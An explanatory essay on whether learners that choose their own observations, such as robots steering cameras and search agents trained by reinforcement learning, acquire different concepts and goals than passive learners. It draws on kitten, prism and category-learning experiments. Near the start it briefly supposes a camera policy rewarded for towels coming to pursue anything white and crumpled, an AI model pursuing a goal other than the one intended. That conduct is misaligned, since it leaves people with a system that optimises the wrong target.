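# Whether agents that choose their own observations learn different concepts and goals

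## What it means for an agent to choose its observations

An active learner's own actions help determine which observations it trains on, whereas a passive learner trains on observations that something else selected. A toddler who picks up a toy and turns it over is learning actively, and so is a language model that runs its own web searches during training. A program that learns to recognise dogs from a file of labelled photographs is learning passively. According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most machine learning is passive because it depends on data that people gathered and labelled, whereas an animal has to gather its own.

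Psychologists and roboticists have argued for decades over whether a learner that chooses its observations comes to know and pursue different things. The answer also matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because it bears on three kinds of failure. In ontology mismatch, a system's categories differ from the ones people use to state what they want. In goal misgeneralization, a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In reward misspecification, the training reward itself is wrong, so it can be high even when the intended outcome does not occur.

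In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley mounted a camera on a fast gimbal at the base of a robot arm and trained two neural networks, one to turn the camera and one to move the arm. In one task, the robot has to put a towel in a bucket when neither is in view at the start. The camera network earns reward when its views let the arm network correctly predict what a human demonstrator did next. Nobody showed the camera network where to look, but it learned to search for the towel and then look for the bucket once the arm had gripped the towel. Suppose someone saves the video from this camera and trains another model to predict each frame from the ones before. That model receives the same images as the camera network but cannot control where the camera points.

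An observation is whatever reaches the learner at one moment, such as a camera frame or a page of search results. An action is what the learner does next, and its policy is the rule that produces actions from the history so far. The loop of observing and acting is then

$$h_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad o_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid h_t,a_t)$$

where $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions, $h_t$ for the history at step $t$, $\pi$ for the policy and $P$ for the environment. *LiteResearcher* (2026) has nearly the same notation for a language model that searches the web, with the model's written reasoning added to the history. Choosing observations comes down to the $a_t$ in the last term. The video model trains on the same string of $o$'s, but another system's $\pi$ produced them.

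Reward is a number that training pushes the policy to increase. A world model is the part of a learner that predicts how the environment changes, given its state and the action. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires hidden states of the environment and a transition model that depends on action. *Active Inference* (2026) cites a review that uses the term more loosely, counting both internal representations of the world and predictors of its future states as world models. A video predictor with no action input would qualify as the second kind. A concept is a distinction that a learner represents and uses, for instance between towels and tablecloths. A goal is an outcome that a learner keeps steering toward when circumstances change. It can differ from what the learner is rewarded for. For example, a camera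 policy rewarded for finding towels might end up seeking anything white and crumpled.

### Five meanings of "active"

The camera-turning robot differs from the video model in five ways at once, and the word "active" gets used for each of them.

*Selection* means that the learner's behaviour decides which observations enter its training data. This doesn't require a moving camera during learning. The Berkeley team recorded demonstrations with a 360° camera, and their camera network practised by choosing which part of each recorded sphere to view, so it could miss the towel but could not move it. *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) uses no moving camera at all. Software warps the images from a fixed stereo camera to imitate two eyes converging on a point. Selection can also be the only role that behaviour plays in learning. Suppose a robot's camera swings toward any motion by a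 fixed reflex and saves its frames without its motor commands, and a network in the same robot later learns from those frames. The robot's behaviour affected the training data only by selecting the frames.

*Action knowledge* means that the learner is told which action came before each observation, whoever chose the action. The video model gains it once someone adds the motor log to the video. Without the log, a picture that slides left could mean that the camera turned right or that the scene moved. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, compare robots that learn from remote-control recordings to the kitten in a 1963 experiment that rode in a trolley while another kitten walked. They add that the robots have one advantage over the kitten, because their recordings can include the motor commands.

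An action is an *intervention* when its setting does not depend on the hidden causes of the outcome, so its effect can be measured from the outcomes that follow. Suppose an operator turns a camera to the door whenever footsteps sound in the corridor, and the recording has no sound. In the log, a turn to the door comes just before a person walks in, so a model trained on that log may well predict that turning the camera brings people into the room. If a random number generator chooses the turns instead, the false connection disappears, even though the model did not choose the turns itself. If the log omits the commands, the turns are still random, but the model benefits only to the extent that it can reconstruct them from the way the whole image shifts.

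*Own-error correction* is training on the consequences of the learner's current mistakes, which machine-learning researchers call on-policy learning. When the camera network loses the towel, its next frames show bare table, and it can learn from them how to recover. A skilled operator's video contains few such frames. Own-error correction usually occurs together with selection, but it can occur without it. For example, a trainer could show a model a fixed series of stills, ask at each one which way the camera should turn, and score the answer without ever turning the camera. The model would learn from its own wrong answers, but those answers wouldn't affect which still it saw next. Some current language-model training is similar. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a reasoning model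 that writes its own solutions to problems from a fixed set and learns from their scores.

The last meaning is *stake*. A learner has a stake in its observations when its reward depends on them, which gives it a reason to prefer some to others. The Berkeley camera network has a stake in its views. So does a learner that gets a point for every frame containing a towel but is bolted to a trolley that someone else pushes, although it can't act on that stake. A camera whose own policy turns it at random can change its view but has no stake in what it sees.

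### Control at the moment of sensing

Neuroscientists studying perception have found the same ambiguity. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026) abandons a single definition of active sensing and distinguishes three forms of control.

In mechanistic control, the agent uses energy to shape the signals that arrive at its sensors. It may change how existing signals reach them, as an animal does when it moves its eyes or sniffs, or it may emit a signal and sense how the environment changes it, as a bat does with its calls. In strategic control, the agent adjusts its sensing in a closed loop, based on what it has sensed so far and its internal state. Agentic control is the choice of how to sense in the first place, together with the authority to make that choice. A robot that drags a touch sensor over a surface along a fixed path has only mechanistic control.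 When a person steers a robot remotely, the person has agentic control and the robot carries out the movements.

Tummala and Hartmann's most instructive case is a person sitting still in a noisy room and listening to one voice. Nothing the listener does alters the sound at the ear, but they decline to call this passive, because the listener may be keeping still on purpose to make less noise and is directing attention to one source among several. This is a problem for any account of learning that equates observations with what reaches the sensor, since two people who hear the same recording but follow different voices will learn different things.

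Experiments can also separate choosing a movement from executing it. In one study that Tummala and Hartmann cite, people identified shapes by touch. They did better when they chose the movements and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter chose. In another, people who traced a maze by touch did worse when they chose the route themselves. It seems that choosing movements can both help and hinder people, and that the task determines which effect is larger.

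This scheme describes how an agent senses, not how it learned. Some robots have a mechanical neck that moves the camera to copy a remote operator's head movements during demonstrations. Hari and colleagues list several such systems. Although the camera moves a great deal, the operator chooses where it points, so a policy trained on the recordings is a passive learner.

### Bodies and activity come apart

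Most robots now called embodied AI learned by imitation. A person drives the robot through a task while a recorder stores images and motor commands, and a network then learns to reproduce the commands. Hoffmann and Patni call the result weakly embodied and argue that a robot that cannot try out actions and see their effects is bound to learn inefficiently. Pezzulo and colleagues describe the training of vision-language-action models, the large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, as predominantly passive. An interactive stage may follow, but it is typically much shorter. Even in the Berkeley robot, only the camera network learns by trial and error, while the arm network imitates recorded demonstrations.

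Language models that search are the opposite case, since they are active but have no body. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) sorts them into models that imitate recorded searches and models that improve through reinforcement learning on their own searches. The search model in *K2-Horizon* is the second kind. It sends a query, receives up to ten candidate documents with short extracts, can fetch the full text of any of them, and then submits an answer, which a judge model compares with the known answer. By the end of training, a typical run was 62,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 84% of those tokens came from the tools.

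The learning algorithm, however, masks those returned tokens, so the model learns to write better queries and answers given the pages it picked, but isn't trained to predict the pages themselves. Selection therefore affects its policy directly, and its world model only through what the policy needs. Passive training on search records can include the page text that active training leaves out. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a search model on 33,000 runs recorded from other companies' models, and the objective as written covers every token of a run, including web text.

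OffSeeker also shows why the label has to depend on how an agent was trained rather than how it behaves. In use it searches the live web constantly, but it learned to do so mostly from other models' searches. It learned from its own runs only in a second stage, when Zhou and colleagues sampled them, had another model grade them, and trained OffSeeker to prefer the better ones. That stage raised its score on a Chinese web-browsing test from 24.2 to 26.6. WebExplorer, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, scored 31.8. The two models differ in data and much else, so the gap cannot be attributed to control over observations.

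| | Passive training | Active training |
|---|---|---|
| **With a body** | Robot policies that imitate remote-control recordings, including the Berkeley arm network | The Berkeley camera network; robots that learn by trial and error |
| **Without a body** | Language models during text pretraining; video models trained on stored footage; OffSeeker in its imitation stage | K2-Horizon's search model during reinforcement learning |

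An agent can also search without changing the world. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that trained on a frozen snapshot of the web and only afterwards used the live one. Its queries determined which pages it read but didn't change them, much as the Berkeley camera network could look around a recorded room.

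The large systems of 2026 typically move across the table during training. K2-Horizon's biggest model first learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of text. It then trained on about 1.9 trillion more, which included recorded runs of AI agents. Finally, copies of it acted in their own environments, with search engines, databases and simulated users. This last stage took 4.7 days. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order for a coding model, with extra pretraining on code before reinforcement learning. World models for robots are moving toward a similar order. *Physical AI* (2026) describes broad pretraining on observations, then training with actions attached, as with the video model V-JEPA 2, then retraining on the states that the deployed system actually reaches. In the terms used above, the video model starts with none of the five, gains action knowledge,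 and may later gain selection and own-error correction.

Today's active systems are therefore poor test cases for a comparison. Before such a model makes its first search, it has presumably learned most of its concepts from text that other people chose.

### Measuring a difference in concepts

Researchers have three main ways to test whether two learners hold different concepts. In *linear readout*, they record the network's internal activity for each image as a list of numbers $z$, then look for fixed weights $w$ and a threshold $b$ such that $w\cdot z+b$ is positive for towels and negative for everything else. If weights fitted on some images also work on others, the network represents the distinction in an easily usable form. Researchers can also compare *similarity structure* by measuring the distance between the internal activities for every pair of items and checking whether items that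 are close together in one learner are close together in the other. Finally, they can test *behaviour in new cases*, such as whether the robot treats a new towel as a towel.

Linear readout and similarity can disagree even in a toy example. Suppose two learners each represent an object with two numbers, one for its kind (towel 1, bucket 0) and one for its position (left 0, right 1). The first learner multiplies kind by ten, and the second multiplies position by ten. Linear readout recovers both facts perfectly from both learners, so by that measure they have the same concepts. But in the first learner, a towel on the left is at distance 1 from a towel on the right and distance 10 from a bucket on the left, while in the second these distances are swapped, so by similarity the learners are organised around different concepts.

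A readout can recover a distinction that the policy never uses, in which case the learner has the information but arguably lacks the concept. Two learners can also behave the same way on every existing test and differently on a new one. For questions about safety, behaviour in new cases is the measure closest to what people care about, but its usefulness depends on which cases are chosen.

### Telling control from data

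Suppose the camera-turning robot does end up with a better concept of a towel than a model trained on ordinary household video. It controlled its camera. It also got better pictures, close up and centred. Write $K(1,D)$ for what a learner knows after collecting data $D$ itself, and $K(0,D)$ for what it knows after merely receiving $D$. The gap between the two learners then splits into two parts:

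$$K(1,D_{act})-K(0,D_{pas})=\big[K(1,D_{act})-K(0,D_{act})\big]+\big[K(0,D_{act})-K(0,D_{pas})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of control with the data held equal, and the second is the effect of better data on a learner without control. A *yoked design* isolates the first by giving a passive learner exactly the input that an active learner generated. If the first bracket is zero, passive learners can get the benefits of active learning from a single reusable recording of an active learner's input.

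*Word learning from a tablet app* shows the method in its simplest form. Some toddlers tapped on a picture to hear its name, and each of the others heard the names that an active child of the same age had picked. The passive children learned the words better. In a check with familiar words, the active children responded faster at first, probably because they had been tapping all along, while the passive children had heard the same names without tapping.

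Another problem is that the data suit the partner who chose them, and a child watching someone else make baffling choices may become confused or lose interest. Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do it yourself*, reduced this problem. Children aged five to seven learned what determines how much water an object displaces. Some predicted each outcome themselves before seeing it. The rest saw predictions attributed to another child but generated by a simulated ideal learner, which started from beliefs like the watching child's own. These predictions agreed with a fully individual simulation 94.6% of the time on average. Children who made their own predictions still did better on new kinds of problems, 75% against 67%, a modest difference that was significant only on a one-tailed test. Neither group chose which experiments to see, so selection cannot explain the difference. Of the five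 meanings, own-error correction is the closest match.

The mismatch is worse with animals because the two members of a pair are different individuals. The psychologist Russell Church pointed out in 1964 that this biases the comparison, and running more pairs does not remove the bias. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, avoids this problem by pairing identical copies of one small language model.

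Training computes a network's final weights from its starting weights, data, random numbers and update rule. A copy that receives all of these unchanged, including every action and reward in the data, must finish with the same weights, whichever agent chose the actions. So when a yoked agent performs worse than its partner, as in a well-known experiment with paired Atari-playing agents, at least one of these must have differed, and the task is to find out which.

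Schulz separates the effect of control from the effect of the training data in two steps. In the first experiment, pairs of copies played a game of two button presses. One copy's rewards depended on its presses, while its twin received the same rewards whatever it pressed. Both then learned a new task, and the copy with control learned faster in all eight pairs. But control had also changed what the copies practised, so that copies with control produced the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while their twins produced it in 634. Schulz then trained more copies on the presses of the copies with control, but without the rewards. These gained 3.35 points over copies with no reward learning, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control. Most of the apparent effect of control could therefore have come from the presses the copies practised.

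The second experiment fixed every answer in advance for both copies and varied only whether rewards depended on the answers. The copy whose rewards did depend on them again learned a new task faster, by 8.67 percentage points, in all 16 pairs. Neither copy chose anything, so this is evidence about rewards that depend on actions, which is a narrower question than choosing observations. Schulz leaves open whether the dependence itself matters or whether any training that pushed the answers steadily in one direction would have the same effect.

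Also in the first experiment, comparing the two groups' answers before the new task began would have misidentified the faster learners on two of the four sequences that the task could ask for. The copies with control started 2.36 and 0.88 points behind their twins on these sequences, but four training updates later they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points.

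## Animals and people given the same input with and without control

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, his first graduate student, published an experiment in which one kitten of each pair walked while the other rode. The idea came from their work with adults. Someone who looks through a wedge-shaped prism sees everything shifted to one side and misses when reaching for an object, but becomes accurate again with practice. In his autobiographical essay *Richard Held*, Held recalls reasoning that if this process can fully undo an artificial error in an adult, it might also correct a newborn's errors, and so explain how sight and movement first become coordinated.

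### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in darkness and put each pair into a lit drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around the drum and turn freely. A linkage passed its movements to a small gondola carrying its partner on the opposite side, so both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way. The partner could move its legs but could not use them to move around the drum.

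The kittens then took three tests. In the first, someone lowered the kitten toward a table. A normal kitten stretches out its forepaws before it touches the surface. In the second, an object came toward the kitten's face, which makes a normal kitten blink. The third was the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface directly beneath one side and far below the other. A kitten that judges depth by sight steps down from a central board onto the shallow side.

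According to Held's later account, the walking kittens passed all three tests after an average of about 30 hours in the drum. The riding kittens failed them after the same exposure, but began to pass within days once they could run around a normal room. Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move themselves to develop visually guided behaviour. In *Rediscovering Richard Held*, Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) describe how the experiment became iconic among theorists who tie perception to action, including those who think seeing consists in knowing how input changes with movement.

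Both kittens saw the same pictures in the drum, but the walker could also tell from its own motor commands which step had come before each change in the view. The rider's commands to its legs had no connection with what it saw. If the data $D$ in a yoked comparison include actions, the two kittens therefore received different data, and the carousel did not isolate the effect of control. The walker chose the route (selection), knew which movement preceded each view (action knowledge) and could see the results of its own missteps (own-error correction). The rider had none of these, apart from whatever it could do by moving its eyes. Intervention hardly mattered, because nothing in the drum moved by itself, so the kittens could not mistake the effect of a hidden cause for the effect of a step. Neither kitten was rewarded for seeing one stripe rather than another, though walking may well have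 been more interesting than riding.

### One eye for walking and one for riding

Riders might also fail because riding harmed them. They may have learned that moving their legs has no effect on what they see, or become reluctant to move at all. Hein, Held and Gower investigated both possibilities in 1970, in experiments that Bermejo and colleagues recount. They put former riders in the walking role for a few hours a day. These kittens needed significantly more hours than constant walkers before they stretched out their paws toward an approaching surface. Harm to the riders may therefore explain some of the original gap, but comparing walkers with riders cannot separate that harm from a benefit to the walkers.

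Next, the researchers let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode, in alternating periods. Each kitten put out its paws and avoided the cliff when using its walking eye, but failed both tests when using its riding eye. This is better evidence than the original experiment, because a generally timid or slow kitten would have failed with both eyes. It doesn't rule out that the kittens paid less attention while riding.

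The last of the 1970 experiments concerned reaching. Kittens raised without sight of their forelegs walk normally under visual guidance and extend their forelegs toward a surface, but they cannot aim them. If only one eye has seen the forelegs, only that eye can guide a reach. Hein later reported that kittens must acquire visually guided walking before they can acquire visually guided reaching. He suspected that all such skills depend in turn on eye movements, which might supply an innate link between vision and movement.

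### Prisms and wheelchairs

In 1958 Held and Hein asked adults to mark where they saw the corners of a square, before and after they had watched their own hand through a prism. While watching, some moved the hand themselves, some let an experimenter move it and some kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves learned to compensate for the prism. In 1961 Held and Bossom found the same with whole-body movement. Among people wearing prisms, those who walked around corrected their sense of direction, while those an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not.

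In 1964 Held and Mikaelian had people propel the wheelchair themselves. These people decided where to go, sent the commands that took them there and saw the results. They still didn't adapt, whereas walkers did. Held and Mikaelian concluded that the feedback has to come from the behaviour that needs to adapt, in this case walking. So choosing their observations and knowing which of their movements had produced them was not enough for people to adapt. Bermejo and colleagues predict that people who wheel themselves would adapt eventually, and practised wheelchair users sooner, because wheeling demands different timing and effort from walking.

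Held also tried to show that self-movement affects how things look as well as where people reach. Some prisms make straight lines look curved, and the curvature fades even if the wearer just stares at lines for a long time. To rule out this effect, Held and Rekosh had people wear the prisms while viewing a scene that contained only randomly scattered spots. Afterwards, people who had walked saw straight lines as curved in the opposite direction. People whom an experimenter had moved along the same route showed a much smaller aftereffect.

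Held and Rekosh's result did not hold up well. In *Motor-sensory feedback and geometry of visual space*, Gyr, Willey and Henry (1979) repeated part of the experiment and found no effect, even with a prism orientation they considered better suited than the original. They suggested that the field might have to re-examine the evidence that movement plays any role in perception.

Bermejo and colleagues cite six more studies, from 1964 to 1972, that found no significant difference in adaptation between self-produced and imposed movement, and two in which people adapted without moving at all. In *An analysis of variables affecting acquisition and decay of adaptation*, a University of Houston thesis, people adapted to prisms under every viewing condition. Their visual judgments shifted by 15–27% and their visually guided movements by 9–20%, with no significant differences between conditions. When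 shifts are that small, an experiment could easily miss a modest benefit of movement. The null results are therefore good evidence that adults can adapt without moving themselves, but weaker evidence that moving makes no difference.

Critics also suggested what passive learners might be using. A person who looks at their hand through a prism sees it in one place and feels it in another, and this conflict is the same whoever moves the hand. Lackner (1974), in *Adaptation to Displaced Vision*, tested the idea with 24 people who could not see their hands. They showed aftereffects if and only if they saw a target in one direction and felt it in another. On this account, moving one's own hand helps to reveal the conflict, but anything else that draws attention to it might do the same. By the mid-1970s the criticism had discouraged Held, who moved on to studying vision in human infants. Decades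 later, he thought the prism work had revealed only a small part of what there was to find.

### Kittens with something to watch

Walk, Shepherd and Miller suspected that the riding kittens had been bored. In 1988 they raised kittens that could not walk around but had something to hold their attention. Some watched toy cars race around a track. Others could ride a go-cart through the room by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side, while kittens that had received similar light but had nothing to hold their attention could not. Walk and colleagues concluded that attention, and probably not self-produced movement, allows kittens to learn about depth.

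The experiment shows that kittens can learn to avoid a cliff without walking, which is a serious problem for Held and Hein's conclusion, but it shows less clearly that attention was the reason. The kittens with the go-cart controlled when their view changed, so they were still active learners. The kittens with the toy cars could move their heads freely and often did. When a head moves sideways, near objects shift across the view faster than far ones, and an animal that knows its own head movement can use the difference to judge depth. Bermejo and colleagues add that attention and head movement may be impossible to separate here, since a kitten that could not explore the scene would probably soon lose interest in it.

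They ran into a similar problem in their own experiment with people, in which blindfolded participants learned to reach for a sound source. Some explored freely, while others had an arm in a sling that the experimenter moved. The free explorers ended up more precise, and the others varied a great deal. One participant in a sling said afterwards that she had been practically asleep, and another that he had concentrated hard on how his arm was moving. The experimenters mostly couldn't detect such differences by watching.

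Attention is not one of the five meanings of "active", but it is the rival explanation for almost every comparison so far:

| Comparison | What the design varied | What it left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Kitten that walked and kitten that rode | Selection of the route, action knowledge, own-error correction | Attention; the rider's leg movements, which had no visual effect |
| Walking eye and riding eye of one kitten | Selection of the route, action knowledge, own-error correction | Attention while riding |
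| Adults who moved themselves and adults whom someone else moved | Action knowledge and own-error correction, and selection if the walkers chose the way | Attention; small head and eye movements |
| Adults who walked and adults who wheeled themselves | Whether the movement was the one to be adapted; both groups had selection and action knowledge | Practice with wheelchairs |
| Kittens with and without toy cars to watch | Interest in the scene, which is close to stake | Head movements, and with them selection and action knowledge |
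| Kittens with and without a switch for the go-cart | Selection and action knowledge, through a head movement | Attention |

None of these designs deliberately varied intervention, and none varied selection while holding action knowledge fixed. Varying selection alone would require comparing people who choose their own path with people who walk the same path on someone else's instructions.

### Helpful, necessary or part of the learning itself

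Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three things people might mean when they say that perceptual learning depends on activity. Activity is *contextual* if it affects learning, for example by making it faster, but learning can happen without it. It is *enabling* if learning cannot happen without it. It is *constitutive* if it is an inseparable part of the learning itself, as moving the pieces is part of playing chess rather than a cause of it.

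The psychologist James Gibson held a contextual view. He thought that voluntary head movements might direct a person's attention to useful patterns in the light, but that passive movements should be enough to reveal them. Irvin Rock, who also studied prism adaptation, likewise thought that movement mattered only for the information it let people register. Eleanor Gibson, who studied how children learn to perceive, took the kitten experiment as support for something closer to the enabling view. Bermejo and colleagues defend the constitutive view. In their account, a learner has to act both to explore how input depends on movement and to have a standard of success, which only an activity with an aim provides.

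The evidence from adults wearing prisms supports the contextual claim. Some people adapted without moving, and even in Held's experiments a few passive participants adapted partly or fully. The kitten experiments don't rule out a weaker enabling claim. Walking isn't necessary, since the kittens with toy cars learned without it, but no one has shown that a kitten can learn to avoid a cliff if it can move neither its body nor its head. If such a kitten failed to learn, the reason might be that it lacked action knowledge rather than the power to choose.

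These experiments can hardly test the constitutive claim. Bermejo and colleagues count directing one's attention as activity, and they accept that learning may happen largely without visible movement, as when a paralysed patient learns to use a brain-computer interface. Any passive participant who learned something must then have been active in their sense. That may be a reasonable way to describe learning, but it gives no reason to expect that a learner that controls its observations will learn more than one that doesn't.

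### The same motion replayed

Another way to equalise input is to record what a moving person's eye receives and show it to someone sitting still. Tummala and Hartmann cite studies in which people judged distances and the slant of surfaces more accurately when they produced the motion themselves than when they watched a replay that created the same motion on the retina. Other researchers have reported similar benefits for judging distance by ear and shape by touch.

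Geometry explains why distance is a good candidate. Suppose a head moves sideways at speed $v$ past an object straight ahead at distance $d$. The object's direction then changes at a rate of about

$$\omega \approx \frac{v}{d}$$

in radians per second. A head moving at 10 centimetres per second past an object one metre away produces a rate of 0.1, and so does a head moving twice as fast past an object twice as far away. The picture alone cannot separate the two cases, but someone who knows $v$ can work out that $d\approx v/\omega$. Action knowledge is enough for this, and it makes no difference who chose the movement.

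A replay removes the motor command, but it also creates a sensory conflict, because signals from the seated viewer's muscles and inner ear indicate that the head is still while the picture indicates that it is moving. To avoid this conflict, Wexler in 2003 showed people ambiguous patterns of motion while they moved their own heads, while an experimenter moved them, or while they moved themselves by turning the wheels of a wheelchair by hand. The same visual motion looked different when people moved their own heads than in the other two conditions. Since people were really moving in all three conditions, Wexler attributed the difference to the motor command. The people turning the wheels were also sending motor commands, so Wexler concluded that the details of the command mattered. This agrees with Held and Mikaelian's finding that wheeling oneself is a poor substitute for walking.

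A study by Rieser and colleagues, also described by Bermejo and colleagues, comes closer to separating the effect of choosing what to observe from the effect of knowing one's own actions. People walked on a treadmill while a tractor pulled it, so the ground passed faster or slower than their steps implied. Their sense of how walking relates to visual motion shifted accordingly, and neither the walking nor the visual motion alone could explain the shift. They learned the new relation even though the apparatus set the mismatch and they had little control over what they saw.

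Control brings no benefit in some touch tasks. According to Tummala and Hartmann, people judge the roughness of a surface about equally well whether they move a finger over it or the surface moves under a still finger. They recognise flat patterns by touch less well when they make the movement themselves. One possible reason is that the nervous system damps touch signals from a moving limb, and another is that steering the hand takes effort that could have gone into perceiving. In both tasks, the person's own movement adds little to the information the skin can pick up without it.

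Except for the treadmill study, these experiments measure what people perceive in the moment, using skills they already have. They show that the brain uses motor commands to interpret its input. A learner who never received those commands would probably find such skills harder to acquire, but replaying motion to experienced adults cannot show this.

### Choosing examples of a category

Yoked experiments on how people learn categories and causes test concepts more directly than experiments with kittens on a visual cliff. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, taught people to sort circles into two groups. The circles varied in size and in the angle of a line across the middle. Some participants designed the circles they wanted classified, while yoked participants saw the same circles with the same answers in the same order. For some people a single feature,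 such as size, determined the group, and for others a combination of size and angle did.

Choosing the circles helped people who had to find the single-feature rule but gave no clear advantage to those who had to combine the two features. Markant and Gureckis argue that general alertness therefore explains the advantage poorly, since it should have helped with both rules. They propose instead that people choose examples to test their current hypothesis. Someone who suspects that size matters and wants to find the dividing line will ask about medium-sized circles. Those answers are of little use to a yoked partner who is still wondering about the angle. When the rule is hard to put into words, the chooser has no good hypothesis to test, so the advantage disappears. If this is right, part of the choosers' advantage comes from the mismatch between partners that Brod and colleagues tried to reduce,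 rather than from control itself.

*The importance of decision making in causal learning from interventions* (Sobel and Kushnir, 2006) reports three experiments on how people learn which parts of a system affect which others. People learned better from interventions they chose themselves than from watching another learner's or carrying out ones the experimenters prescribed, so carrying out the action was not what helped. Observers did less badly when the order of the interventions made the reasoning behind them easier to see. This suggests that passive learners do worse partly because they don't know why each intervention was chosen, which a teacher or written commentary could in principle explain.

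### Concepts or the guidance of movement

These category and causal experiments measure distinctions that people apply to new cases, so they are evidence about concepts. But they use short laboratory tasks with a few features or parts, and they mostly test how quickly or accurately people learn the answer the experimenter chose. They don't show active and passive learners settling on different categories.

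The kittens that rode may have failed on the cliff because they didn't perceive depth, or because they perceived it but hadn't learned that steps lead into drops. Kittens would do equally badly in either case, but most of the follow-up evidence favours the second explanation. Guided walking and guided reaching develop separately, and wheeling oneself around doesn't teach a person to walk while wearing prisms. Karen Adolph's studies of infants, which Bermejo and colleagues cite, also fit the second explanation. Infants who have learned while crawling to avoid a risky drop do not automatically avoid it once they start to walk, although a general concept of a dangerous drop ought to carry over from crawling to walking.

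The experiment with alternating eyes is harder to interpret. A kitten that avoids the cliff with one eye open can respond to depth, so its failure with the other eye looks like a missing connection between that eye and the legs. But the eye that was open while the kitten rode may also have provided no usable information about depth, so the kitten may not have seen the drop with it. All three of Held and Hein's tests required a movement, so they could not distinguish between these explanations. A better test would reward a riding kitten for telling near surfaces from far ones with a response it already makes reliably, such as turning its head toward food. If it passed that test and still stepped off the cliff, the deficit would be in using sight to guide its movements.

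## Sensorimotor contingencies: learning how input depends on movement

A kitten that rode in the carousel may have seen the drop without knowing how to avoid it. One influential theory makes seeing the drop hard to separate from knowing how to act on it, because it holds that seeing a drop partly means knowing how the view would change if one moved. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) argue that vision is a skill of exploring the world, not a picture of it inside the brain. The skill depends on knowing *sensorimotor contingencies*, the lawful relations between movements and the changes in input they cause.

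O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster scrambles the cables. The engineers no longer know which lever drives which motor or which light belongs to which sensor, but they can work it out by pressing buttons and watching what changes. The brain has a similar problem, since nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as coming from the eye or the ear.

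According to Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, the softness of a sponge lies in what happens when someone squeezes it. Someone resting a hand lightly on a sponge may feel the same pressure as they would on a stone, and can tell the two apart only by pressing and feeling whether the surface gives way.

### Contingencies of the eye and of the object

O'Regan and Noë distinguish two kinds of contingency, one of which comes from the sense organ. When the eyes turn, the whole image shifts and distorts. When they blink, it goes blank, and when the body moves forward, it expands. Blinking has no effect on hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. In their view, these differences are what make seeing different from hearing.

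Other contingencies come from the object. A coin looks round from the front and elliptical when tilted, and a pitcher's handle disappears behind the body when someone turns the pitcher. O'Regan and Noë say the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved. Touch follows different rules for the same shapes, since a hand can close around a whole small object at once.

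Their best example is a long straight line. When the eye moves along it, the image on the retina stays the same, because every receptor that was on the line is still on it. This would still be true if someone scrambled the optic nerve or if the eye's lens made the line look wavy. A learner could therefore recognise straightness from the effect of a movement without knowing how its own eye encodes images.

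A perceiver has *mastery* of such rules when it is tuned to them, as a working missile guidance system is tuned to the way its target shifts when the missile turns. This knowledge is practical, and most people could not put it into words. O'Regan and Noë add that a perceiver sees only while it is using this mastery, and is aware of what it sees only if it also uses the mastery in thinking and planning.

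Pak distinguishes two meanings of "contingency". Suppose a ribbon ties a baby's arm to a mobile above the cot. The physical relation between arm and mobile is a *constraint*, and it's the same whoever moves the arm. The baby's way of playing with the mobile is a *habit*, which develops only as the baby acts and responds to the result. A passive learner could in principle learn the constraint from a recording, but a habit depends on the learner's own policy.

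*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated infant that came to move the limb connected to the mobile more than its other limbs, as real infants do. The model reproduced the infants' behaviour only when it predicted the outcomes of its actions, explored, moved with some random noise and had realistic motor control. This is evidence about how infants acquire the habit, but it doesn't show how much a learner could pick up about the mobile by watching.

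### From mastery to perception

The theory bears on active and passive learning through an argument like this one:

1. Nerve signals do not show by themselves what they are about.
2. What separates seeing from hearing, and a round thing from a square one, is how the input would change with movement.
3. To see something as round, a creature must therefore have mastered the relevant patterns of change and be using that mastery.
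4. A creature can gain this mastery only by moving and registering what changes.
5. So a creature that has never controlled its own input cannot see things as round.

O'Regan and Noë defend the first three steps. The fourth is an addition to their argument, but it is needed to draw any conclusion about how a creature has to learn.

One objection to the first step is that wiring can label a signal, since the optic and auditory nerves go to different parts of the brain. O'Regan and Noë reply that this doesn't explain why activity in one place should feel like seeing. That may be a fair reply about conscious experience, but it matters less for what a system can learn, because an engineer can label the channel that carries a robot's camera feed.

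*Sensory substitution* is relevant to the second step. A substitution device turns the signals of one sense into those of another, such as a camera image into vibrations on the skin. O'Regan and Noë cite reports that people who use these devices have experiences that seem visual, which makes sense if rules of change, rather than particular nerves, make an experience visual. A critic could reply that the users feel vibrations and infer what is in front of them, as a reader of Braille infers words from dots.

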